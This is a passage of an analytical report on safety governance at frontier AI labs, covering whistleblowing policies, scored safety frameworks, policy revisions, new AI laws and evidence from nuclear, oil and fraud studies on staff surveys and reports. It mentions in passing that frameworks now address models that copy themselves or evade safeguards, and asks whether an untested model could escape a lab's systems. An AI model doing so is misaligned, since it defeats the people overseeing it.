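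The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin-based group that supports insiders at AI companies, notes that Anthropic's procedure is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Different policies, which Anthropic had not published at the time, covered lawbreaking and other misconduct.

The procedure also does not cover harm that the policy allows. Suppose evaluators who used to get three weeks with a new model now get four days, and every report still appears on time. Vaughan found this kind of decline at NASA. An evaluator who objects has a serious concern but no breach to report. They have some protection if they raise the concern in public, because Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid criticism of the company) to stop anyone from doing so.

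### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, sets out two routes for staff concerns, one for misconduct and one for "AI Safety Concerns".

Misconduct includes fraud, harassment, security violations and intentional breaches of OpenAI's AI safety policies. Staff can report it to a manager, to the compliance, legal or human resources teams, or through an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigation team, which gathers documents and interviews the people involved. Whoever made the report should normally receive an update within 30 days. In some cases, such as retaliation, the company may check in with them again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

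Under OpenAI's policy, AI safety concerns include unsafe model behaviour, gaps in testing or launch processes, and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI encourages staff to raise them in ordinary work discussions first, but anyone can go to the compliance team or use the hotline at any time. The compliance team then consults experts to check whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are, or it may take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. The team tells the person who raised the concern when the review ends, but the policy sets no deadline.

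There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently. Researchers disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe, and interviewing everyone involved like a suspect would discourage the open argument that OpenAI says it wants. The test is also a good one, because a reviewer who had asked before *Challenger*'s launch whether the top officials knew of the engineers' objections could have stopped it.

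But the word "intentional" is a problem, because drift is seldom intentional. The three teams in the invented lab would probably all have said that starting early was normal practice. At OpenAI, a report about them could easily count as a safety concern and so take the route without a formal investigation. The reviewer might then close the case after finding that the managers knew about the early starts and were comfortable with them, as NASA headquarters was with the burned O-rings.

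AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI's opinion is useful because it often criticises the industry, but it had sent OpenAI detailed comments on the previous version and so was partly judging the response to its own advice. The policy covers contractors and interns as well as employees, and allows anyone to go to a regulator without telling OpenAI first. Staff are still not free to disclose everything publicly. OpenAI's announcement of the policy (2026) says that current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

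In the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies said they protect people who report in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong. But according to AIWI, many employees of AI companies do not know, understand or trust their employer's policy. AIWI campaigns on the subject, so it has an interest in finding a problem, but if it is right, even a well-written policy will bring in few reports.

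### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI tried to measure how much these documents commit companies to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which cover identifying, analysing and reducing risks, as well as governance. Each of the 780 scores comes with a reason, supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others, which drew on risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Campos is also an author of the study, so a different team might have chosen different criteria.

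Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Scores for inward scanning were low. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or lower on risk culture, although scores on whether staff can speak up varied widely. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail.

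Technical difficulty does not seem to explain these low scores. For each area, Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing promise on every criterion. In governance it would score 75 per cent, against a median of 20. In risk analysis it would score only 39 per cent, because on many criteria no company has made a good promise. One explanation the researchers offer is that governance can borrow from older industries, whereas analysing AI risks still needs new methods. If so, a company could quickly improve its promises about its internal practices by copying its competitors.

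Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that labs get credit for making a commitment, whether or not it is a good one, and that the scores depend on the scorers' judgement. The scores are also out of date for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have since published new documents.

Most importantly, a framework may not describe what a company does in practice. OpenAI opened its anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024. The next month, The Information recounts, the company drew criticism for requiring departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI has since dropped the requirement. A scorer who read only about the hotline would have given the company credit for encouraging people to speak up, even though departing employees had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. A scorer could also underrate a small company that handles complaints well but has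 no written policy.

### Revisions as a record of changing norms

The frameworks are better evidence of changes in a company's standards, because each version has a date. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They point out that unless a company logs and explains its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is learning from experience or lowering its standards. Anthropic keeps such a log, which makes its changes unusually easy to trace and the company a good example to study. This does not prove that Anthropic has drifted further than companies that explain less.

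In October 2024 Anthropic published the results of a review of its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage arguably required an update. Some tests did not use basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to show that a model was as far below the danger level as the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk.

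By publishing these lapses, Anthropic scanned its own practices in a way that few companies do in public. Its remedy is harder to judge. It replaced the three-month deadline with a six-month one, and the required safety margin with a more general requirement. It explained that the short deadline had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly, and that nobody could yet measure the margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but NASA also had technical reasons each time it accepted more damage to the O-rings. In both cases, the organization departed from its rule and then moved the rule closer to its practice. One such change proves little, so an internal review would need to follow the rules over several revisions.

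Some later changes also loosened the policy. In May 2025, the month it first put one set of safeguards into force, Anthropic narrowed a security standard in that set to no longer require protecting models against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, so the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk. In July 2026 it stopped promising unredacted risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and promised them to at least 200 people instead, citing sensitive content and the company's growth. Other changes tightened the policy. Since April 2026, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

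OpenAI also changed its framework in April 2025, revising an earlier promise not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the clearer risk categories and the new attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were worried.

### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

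Anthropic made its largest policy change on 24 February 2026. The old policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did, which meant pausing if it could not. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises that Anthropic will meet the industry-wide standard alone.

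Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons. The danger thresholds turned out to be much vaguer in practice than on paper. In biology, for example, its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

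Politics was another reason. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in as models approached the thresholds, but governments had moved slowly and shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth.

One company may be unable to provide some of the safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting models against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

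All three rest on an argument about competition. If one careful developer pauses and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. In its new policy, Anthropic therefore promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its leading competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. In other situations it may pause but doesn't have to.

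The argument about competition is serious, because a pause by one company might do little good. Keeping a promise that the company no longer believed in would also have been misleading. The rewrite differs from what happened at NASA, where people stopped noticing that their standard had moved. Anthropic announced the change, explained it and published the old text beside the new.

But being open about the change does not settle whether Anthropic should have made it. Its central reason is a form of the commercial pressure that Rasmussen blamed for drift. The company also changed the rule before it had to obey the most demanding part, choosing to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". A commitment offers little protection if a company can change it just before it becomes hard to keep, however good the reasons. Anthropic could answer that its old policy had never defined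 most of those higher levels, so it abandoned less than critics suppose.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement that described Anthropic as "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February rewrite. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November there were more than 1,000, according to the centre's newsletter.

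The statement shows that the change lost Anthropic some trust, including among safety researchers. It is weak evidence about conduct inside the company, because its complaint about the rewrite concerns a published document, where outsiders could see the change and object. They have no such record of changes in working habits, such as how long evaluators get with a model. The signatories also range from people who would like AI development to slow down to people who would like it to speed up.

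### European law: a duty to promote a healthy risk culture

The European Union has the most detailed inward requirements. Its AI Act places duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and they can show that they comply by signing the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Most of the code's chapter on safety and security looks outward. Companies must identify severe risks, test their models for them, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. But one measure requires them to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the code lists examples of what would indicate one:

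- leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff
- staff can question and challenge decisions about severe risks
- the people who assess risks have enough independence, and suitable incentives, to judge them without bias
- anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework
- staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report
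- the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find
- the company does not retaliate against workers who take well-founded concerns about severe risks to the authorities

The items on surveys and on the use of reporting channels are the most valuable, because a company cannot satisfy them just by publishing a policy. It has to survey its staff or count their reports, and the results might be embarrassing. However, the items are only examples, so a company can promote a healthy culture in other ways, and it does not have to publish any survey results.

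Anthropic's policy does not list a staff survey among its governance duties. OpenAI's governance framework has no section on risk culture or whistleblowing, although it is the company's public summary of its plans under the code. Either company may run surveys that these documents don't mention. Outsiders could follow the trend if the companies published even three figures a year: the share of staff who answered the survey, the share who would feel comfortable raising a concern, and the share who know where to take it.

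The code also requires companies to assess their frameworks at least once a year, including whether they have followed them. OpenAI promises to write and carry out a repair plan if it finds that it has not followed its framework. But signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes the measure on culture.

### American law: hotlines, deadlines and audits

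California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes fewer duties concerning labs' internal practices than the European code does, but defines them more exactly. Its outward-facing duties apply to large developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a certain size. These developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, report on new models before release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

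The law requires a large developer to give certain employees an anonymous way to report a serious danger or a breach of the act. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused of wrongdoing in the report. The law also bans retaliation. The monthly updates are useful because a manager who repeatedly reports no progress leaves a record of having ignored the problem. That record shows how long the company took to act after hearing about the problem, though not necessarily how long it took to detect it.

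The channel's weakness is that the law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator qualifies, but an engineer on a product team who notices colleagues skipping a test may not. OpenAI's own policy is broader and lets anyone who works for the company raise a safety concern.

A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies a reason to check their own compliance, but also to promise little. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored already rely on phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development.

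Both leading developers now keep their legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework for the law and its Preparedness Framework for its own, sometimes stricter, rules. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The division is practical because laws define risks in their own ways. But it probably also lets a company weaken the more ambitious document, as Anthropic did in February, without changing the one a court would enforce.

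New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mostly concerns what developers disclose to outsiders. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The act does not create an anonymous staff channel like California's, so employees will have to rely on New York's general whistleblower law. The deadline could still affect internal practices, because a company can meet it only if the engineer who notices a problem tells the lawyers almost at once. A late report would suggest that problems are reported slowly inside the company.

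Unlike the California and New York laws, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits. It is the first state law to do so, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits beginning in 2028. How much the audits reveal about a lab's internal practices will depend on what the auditors examine. Auditors who only compare a company's documents with its framework may learn little more than Anthropic's procedural reviewer does. By also talking to the people who run the tests, they could find out whether those people have enough time and what happens when they ask for more.

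## What safety culture surveys predict in other industries

Large companies usually use questionnaires to learn how their staff see safety, because an auditor can interview only so many people. Factories, hospitals, oil companies and nuclear plants have done this for decades, and some kept accident records good enough to show whether low scores came before the accidents. Managers hoped the surveys would give them early warning. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (Cooper and Phillips, 2004) reported that researchers had struggled for 25 years to find evidence linking the scores to safety performance. Larger studies have since found a modest link.

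### From a questionnaire to a score

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, describe how they built a survey for American nuclear plants. They began with 110 statements, drawn from industry guidance, the regulator's inspections, earlier surveys and expert advice. Staff rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), or ticked a box to say they did not know. The statements included "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals", "My supervisor is usually available when I have a question or problem", and one about whether people were afraid to tell their supervisor about their own mistakes. The researchers then dropped statements that confused people, repeated one another or did not fit with the rest, which left 60 in nine groups such as management commitment, willingness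 to raise concerns, and questioning attitude.

The researchers average each person's answers, then average those scores across the site. A site's average can hide a group with much lower scores. The American plants averaged 5.61 out of 7. A hypothetical plant where nine in ten workers answered 6 to every question and one in ten answered 2 would score almost the same, 5.6, even if the unhappy tenth was the entire night shift. Researchers therefore check whether people who work together give similar answers before treating an average as a description of the site. A company can also look at the scores team by team.

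The wording of survey questions matters too. Staff agreed almost unanimously with statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". These statements averaged 6.54, and their scores had little connection with plant performance, probably because people at good and bad plants alike believe this of themselves. Zohar and Luria (2005) argue that a safety climate survey should capture the priorities a company acts on rather than its declared policy. By that standard, an AI lab would learn more by asking "What happened the last time a safety test threatened a launch date?" than by asking whether safety is important.

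### Do low scores come before injuries?

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 90 studies from workplaces including steel mills, hospitals and shops. It measured the link between safety climate and accidents as a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means that workplaces with better climate scores tended to have fewer accidents, while zero means that scores and accidents had no straight-line relationship.

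Each person's own view of the safety climate had a correlation of only −0.14 with that person's accidents, while a group's shared view had a correlation of −0.39 with the group's accidents. Christian and colleagues suggest that people agree about the climate only when something definite in the workplace has shaped their opinions. A more mundane explanation is that one person's accidents are rare and depend heavily on luck, whereas a group has enough accidents for a pattern to appear.

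Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. The square of −0.39 is about 0.15, so differences in climate account for about 15 per cent of the differences in accidents between groups. The other 85 per cent includes the effects of how dangerous the work is, the state of the equipment and chance. For individuals, climate accounts for 2 per cent of the differences in accidents.

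Only 12 of the 90 studies followed workplaces over time, so in the others the accidents may have caused the low scores. Suppose a roofer falls off a ladder in March, and in June a researcher asks the crew about the current safety climate and any accidents over the past year. The crew may rate safety poorly because they saw their colleague fall. Their answers would then be no use as a warning, since the manager already knows about the fall.

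In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) tested whether safety climate predicts injuries or injuries predict climate by separating studies according to which was measured first. In ten sets of results, the injuries came before the survey, and their correlation with the group's climate was −0.29. In eleven, the survey came first, and the correlation was −0.24. Each therefore seems to predict the other. Injuries were the slightly better predictor, but Beus and colleagues call the difference very small.

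The −0.24 is more useful to a lab because it describes a survey used as a forecast. It accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in injuries. If scores and injury rates both followed a bell curve, a workplace in the worse half for climate would have about a 58 per cent chance of being in the worse half for injuries, against 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. That is enough to help an inspector decide where to look first, but not enough to justify shutting down a plant.

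Beus and colleagues also estimated that the true correlation could lie anywhere from −0.65 to +0.18 depending on the workplace, so in some places a survey might predict nothing. The correlation weakened as the period after the survey got longer. The best single predictor was whether staff thought management was committed to safety. Its correlation with later injuries was −0.30, and it was the only topic for which the estimated range was entirely below zero.

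Some safety climate surveys included irrelevant questions, and half of those surveys asked how dangerous the work was. People in dangerous jobs get hurt more often, however careful their employer is, so these questions made the link between past injuries and safety climate look stronger than it was. An AI lab could easily make the same mistake by asking staff how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. The answers would mostly measure their views on the technology rather than the lab's own habits.

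Underreporting, by contrast, may make a real connection between safety climate and injuries look weaker. Beus and colleagues cite an American government audit suggesting that workers fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline. A company with frightened workers may therefore get a poor climate score but record few injuries.

### Sixty-three nuclear plants

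At nuclear plants, as at AI labs, the accidents people fear most are too rare to use as outcomes, so Morrow and colleagues used smaller, more frequent problems instead. In the summer of 2010 they collected usable survey answers from 2,876 people at 63 sites, or 97 per cent of the operating plants in the United States. About half of those invited took part. They compared each site's average answers with eleven measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

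Plants with better scores had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns in both years. They also had fewer human errors in 2010 and fewer safety complaints from staff to the regulator in 2011. The overall score correlated most strongly (−0.45) with chemical impurities in the plant's systems the following year, a sign of poor housekeeping. It correlated statistically significantly with six of the eleven measures in 2010 and seven in 2011. In most of those cases, it accounted for between 7 and 20 per cent of the differences between plants.

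| Study | What the researchers compared | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | One person's view of the climate and that person's accidents | −0.14 | 2% |
| Christian and colleagues | A group's shared view and the group's accidents | −0.39 | 15% |
| Beus and colleagues | A group's injuries and its view of the climate afterwards | −0.29 | 8% |
| Beus and colleagues | A group's view of the climate and its injuries afterwards | −0.24 | 6% |
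| Morrow and colleagues | A plant's score and its unplanned shutdowns in the same year | −0.37 | 14% |
| Morrow and colleagues | A plant's score and its unplanned shutdowns in the next year | −0.27 | 7% |

This is probably the most relevant study for AI labs, but it does not show that managers learned anything new from the survey. Staff filled it in between June and August, and the 2010 figures cover the whole year, so some of the shutdowns had already happened. The 2011 figures avoid that problem, but a plant with long-standing faults would do badly in both years, and its managers might have predicted that from its 2010 record without a survey. Morrow and colleagues also warn that a single survey cannot establish cause and effect.

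Studies that follow the same workplaces for longer have given mixed results. Morrow and colleagues describe a study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations, where a better safety climate went with fewer accidents, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance and the pattern was much weaker in the second year. In a five-year study, climate did not predict the next year's accident rate. It did predict how motivated people were to work safely, which influenced how safely they behaved, and safe behaviour predicted fewer accidents. A weak correlation is unsurprising with that many steps between the questionnaire and the accident.

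Specialists sum up the evidence very differently. He (2019), in *How it safety climate formed*, calls safety climate a robust predictor of safety outcomes, while Steijn (2024) concludes that science has not yet settled whether culture and performance are related at all. These views conflict less than they seem to, because an effect can appear in many studies and still be weak. Steijn's doubt seems stronger on the question that matters most to managers, which is whether raising the climate score would prevent accidents. A 2013 review led by Renata Morello, which Steijn cites, found only limited evidence that hospital programmes to improve safety culture work, and it judged them largely by whether climate scores improved. PNNL, a national laboratory that reviewed the research for the US nuclear regulator, called for more attention to how organisations create and maintain a safety culture.

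### Good scores before an accident

Snorre Alpha is an oil and gas platform in the northern North Sea. On 28 November 2004, its crew were pulling a length of steel lining out of a damaged well. This created suction that drew gas up from the reservoir. The gas escaped through a worn section of pipe and came out of the seabed. It could have ignited but did not, and the crew regained control of the well.

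The operator, Statoil (now Equinor), found that its people had planned the job badly, underestimated the risk and not followed company documents, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak*. A longer analysis a year later found weaknesses in organisation, management, systems and work processes, the company announced in *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (Equinor, 2005). Outside researchers Wackers and Coeckelbergh went further in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (2008), blaming a culture of optimising business performance that had spread to safety-critical work.

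Researchers surveyed the platform's safety culture in 2003, before the blowout. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the results with two investigations of the blowout and found that the survey had given no warning. The crew had described the platform favourably. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, describe the relationship between the survey and the investigations as inverse.

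One platform is limited evidence. Statoil had become operator only in 2003, the field's third in about four years, so the organisation may have changed after the survey. Hindsight may also have influenced the investigators' conclusions. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of Norwegian petroleum regulation, warns that investigators who blame a poor culture may stop searching for causes too soon.

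But Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues found much the same thing in a Dutch air force helicopter squadron, where the survey and the accident were only a few weeks apart. In 2013 one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. The survey had used five descriptions of working life for each topic instead of a rating scale. They ranged from a poor safety culture to an excellent one, and people picked the one that fitted. The squadron came out as very mature in how it balanced safety against the mission and in how it handled rule-breaking, both of which accident investigators named as causes.

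This evidence is thin as well. Only 31 of the squadron's 76 members replied, and the researchers had to judge which of the investigators' findings matched which survey topic. Not all the answers were favourable, either. On one question, 32 per cent indicated that crews also broke rules for operational advantage. Someone reading the individual answers might have followed that up, but the overall rating alone would have given them no reason to.

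Both cases fit Vaughan's doubts about staff surveys. A survey can collect worries that staff keep to themselves, but it is a poor way to find a danger that none of them is worried about.

### Bad scores that changed nothing

In March 2010, Transocean had consultants from Lloyd's Register survey and interview its staff, including the crew of its Deepwater Horizon rig, which was drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The national commission that investigated the rig's later explosion published some of the results in 2011. About 46 per cent of the crew members surveyed felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15 per cent felt that there were not always enough people to do the work safely. The consultants wrote that Transocean's front-line crews "don't always know what they don't know". Five weeks after the consultants left the rig, on 20 April, gas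 from the well exploded and killed 11 people.

The survey found fear of reprisal five weeks before the accident, but the finding made no difference. Five weeks was very little time to change how a crew treats bad news, but it was enough to phone the rig and ask what people were afraid to report. The survey raised the chance of detection, but the response stayed close to zero, and so did the product of the two.

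The survey did not really predict the explosion. The consultants also rated the rig as relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management. The immediate problem was that the crew and BP's staff misread a pressure test and wrongly concluded that the well was sealed, and nothing in the published results concerned this. It is also unclear how alarming the 46 per cent figure should have seemed, since many rigs with frightened workers do not explode.

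Surveys can also find the same problem year after year. The American nuclear regulator checks whether workers at power plants feel free to raise concerns, yet the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) reports that many surveys of the regulator's own staff had found an unacceptable share afraid of reprisal. The Union is an advocacy group that often criticises the regulator, but its evidence here came from the regulator's employees.

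### What BP's injury figures left out

Executives from BP and Transocean were visiting the Deepwater Horizon on the day it exploded, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an accident that kept anyone off work. The record was accurate, but it didn't measure the risk of an explosion.

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The overflow ignited, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mistakenly taken falling injury rates as a sign that its refineries were under control.

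The panel bases its explanation on the difference between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety means preventing slips, falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, while process safety means keeping dangerous substances inside the pipes and tanks. A refinery can cut its injury rate by making everyone wear gloves and hold the handrail, but these measures won't repair a broken level gauge or a corroded valve. Small injuries happen often enough to track monthly, so managers watch them and receive bonuses for reducing them. An explosion may not happen for twenty years, and until then the injury figures can look excellent even if the equipment is unsafe.

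A survey of workers at BP's Texas City refinery was a better guide to the danger there than the injury statistics. In January 2005, two months before the explosion, the consultancy Telos delivered a study of the refinery based on questionnaires from more than 1,000 workers and about 100 interviews. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the disaster, later highlighted the study's main finding, that people at the site had an exceptional fear of a catastrophe.

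In the earlier studies, Christian and colleagues, like Beus and colleagues, mostly counted injuries, so their results are weak evidence of how well a survey would predict a disaster. In the nuclear study, the overall survey score was related to reactor shutdowns but had no significant correlation with the rate of workplace accidents in either year. This may hint that a survey about nuclear safety tracks process safety better than personal safety, although shutdowns are far less serious than a meltdown.

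AI labs also have frequent events they can count, such as harmful answers to users and accounts banned for misuse. A falling rate of harmful answers is good news, but it doesn't show whether an untested model could get out of the lab's internal systems, just as BP's injury rate didn't show the condition of its gauges.

### What carries over to an AI lab

The findings that transfer most easily to AI labs are about which questions to ask. Questions about whether managers are committed to safety predicted injuries best, and the crew of the Deepwater Horizon reported fear of reprisal. A lab could survey its employees about both right away. If 3,000 employees each spent 20 minutes on the survey, it would take 1,000 hours in total, a bit more than half of one person's working year.

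Calibrating the answers would be much harder. With 63 plants, a correlation of about 0.25 is enough to distinguish it from chance. With ten leading AI developers, it would have to exceed about 0.63, far stronger than any in the table above. Researchers would need about 130 labs to reliably detect a correlation of −0.24. So nobody will be able to say any time soon that a score of 4.8 at an AI company is dangerous and 5.3 is fine.

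A lab could do better by comparing its own teams, or the same team over time, and by using frequent, minor problems as the outcome, as the nuclear researchers did. It might count safety tests that finished late, monitoring alerts that nobody opened within a day, and launches that went ahead over an evaluator's objection. If the teams with the worst survey scores later had more of these problems, the lab would have some reason to trust its survey.

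Small teams are also hard to survey. Morrow and colleagues aimed for at least 30 replies from each plant. In a team of eight evaluators, one person who answers 2 instead of 6 lowers the average by half a point, and everyone can guess who it was. Publishing results only for larger groups, the usual protection, would merge the evaluators with hundreds of product engineers and hide the opinions the lab most needs. For teams of this size, interviews by an outsider who keeps no names are probably better than a questionnaire.

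It is hard to guess whether AI researchers would answer more honestly than refinery workers. The researchers can find another job quickly, so they have less to fear from an angry manager. But many own shares in the company, and many joined because they believe in what it is doing. Staff who share the founders' optimism could sincerely give very high scores, as the Dutch helicopter crews may have done.

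Because AI labs work quickly, any survey result stays useful for less time. In the studies that ran the survey first, researchers then counted injuries for about nine months on average, and the survey predicted injuries less well as that period grew. A lab that releases a major model every 110 days would release two or three in nine months, perhaps with different teams and rules for each. Asking the same ten questions every quarter would suit such a lab better than asking 60 once a year, provided that staff see enough change in response to their answers to keep taking part.

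Good and bad scores should also be treated differently. Favourable scores were poor evidence of safety on Snorre Alpha and in the Dutch squadron, while people's fears at Texas City and on the Deepwater Horizon were worth investigating. Four cases cannot establish a rule, but a false alarm would lead to a few days of interviews, and a missed warning could do far more harm. Before sending out the survey, a sensible lab would decide which result will trigger those interviews, who will carry them out, and which director will hear the findings within the month.

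## What staff reports detect in other organisations

A survey can show that a night shift is afraid to admit mistakes, but the company learns what the mistakes were only if somebody reports them. Fraud offers the best measure of how much staff reports add to other checks, because courts and journalists write so much about public frauds that researchers can often work out who exposed them.

### Who uncovers fraud

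Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits, excluding weak ones such as those that settled for less than $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who had started the exposure. This was sometimes not the person the press called the whistleblower. For the energy company Enron, for example, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, an employee.

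Someone other than the company's management or board prompted the exposure of 152 of the cases. Employees did so in 17 per cent of these, more than any other group. External auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, together did so about as often as employees alone.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, asks its members about cases they have worked on. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries. Tips exposed 43 per cent of them, and 55 per cent of the tips came from employees. Employee tips therefore exposed about 24 per cent of the cases (0.43 × 0.55), while internal audit exposed 15 per cent. The employee share may be higher, because some of the anonymous tips probably came from employees too.

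| Dyck and colleagues: large US companies | Share | ACFE: organisations of all sizes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Tips from employees | about 24% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% | Other tips | about 19% |
| News media | 13% | Internal audit | 15% |
| Industry regulators | 13% | Management review | 13% |
| External auditors | 10.5% | External auditors | 3% at most |
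| SEC | 7% | Police and other law enforcement | 2% |

The two studies cover different kinds of fraud. Half of ACFE's cases cost $104,000 or less, and most involved theft, which a colleague may notice. Dyck and colleagues looked at scandals big enough for shareholders to sue over. Their 17 per cent is probably too low, because they left out cases that companies disclosed themselves, some of which may have begun with an employee telling a manager, and could not rule out that employees had secretly tipped off some of the journalists. The table gives shares of the frauds that came to light, since neither study could count the rest. The share of all fraud that employees expose must be smaller than their share of detected fraud.

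Tips are also slow. In ACFE's cases, frauds exposed by tips had typically been going on for 12 months. Automated monitoring of transactions typically caught frauds after seven months, but it caught only about 3 per cent of them. Frauds by owners and executives ran for a median of 23 months before detection, compared with eight months for those by ordinary employees. Executives can override controls, and their staff have more to lose by accusing them. This is discouraging for an AI lab, because senior people often make the decisions it most needs to hear complaints about, such as cutting a safety test short.

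Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. Under American law, a person who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. These rewards matter most in industries such as healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of healthcare frauds but only 14 per cent of frauds in other industries.

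Speaking up without a reward usually left employees worse off. Of those who gave their names, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. That is fewer than twenty people, and many of them told reporters they would not do it again. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave whistleblowers at listed companies new protection, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it had any effect. A ban on retaliation, like the one in California's AI law, may produce few reports by itself.

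### Two million hotline reports

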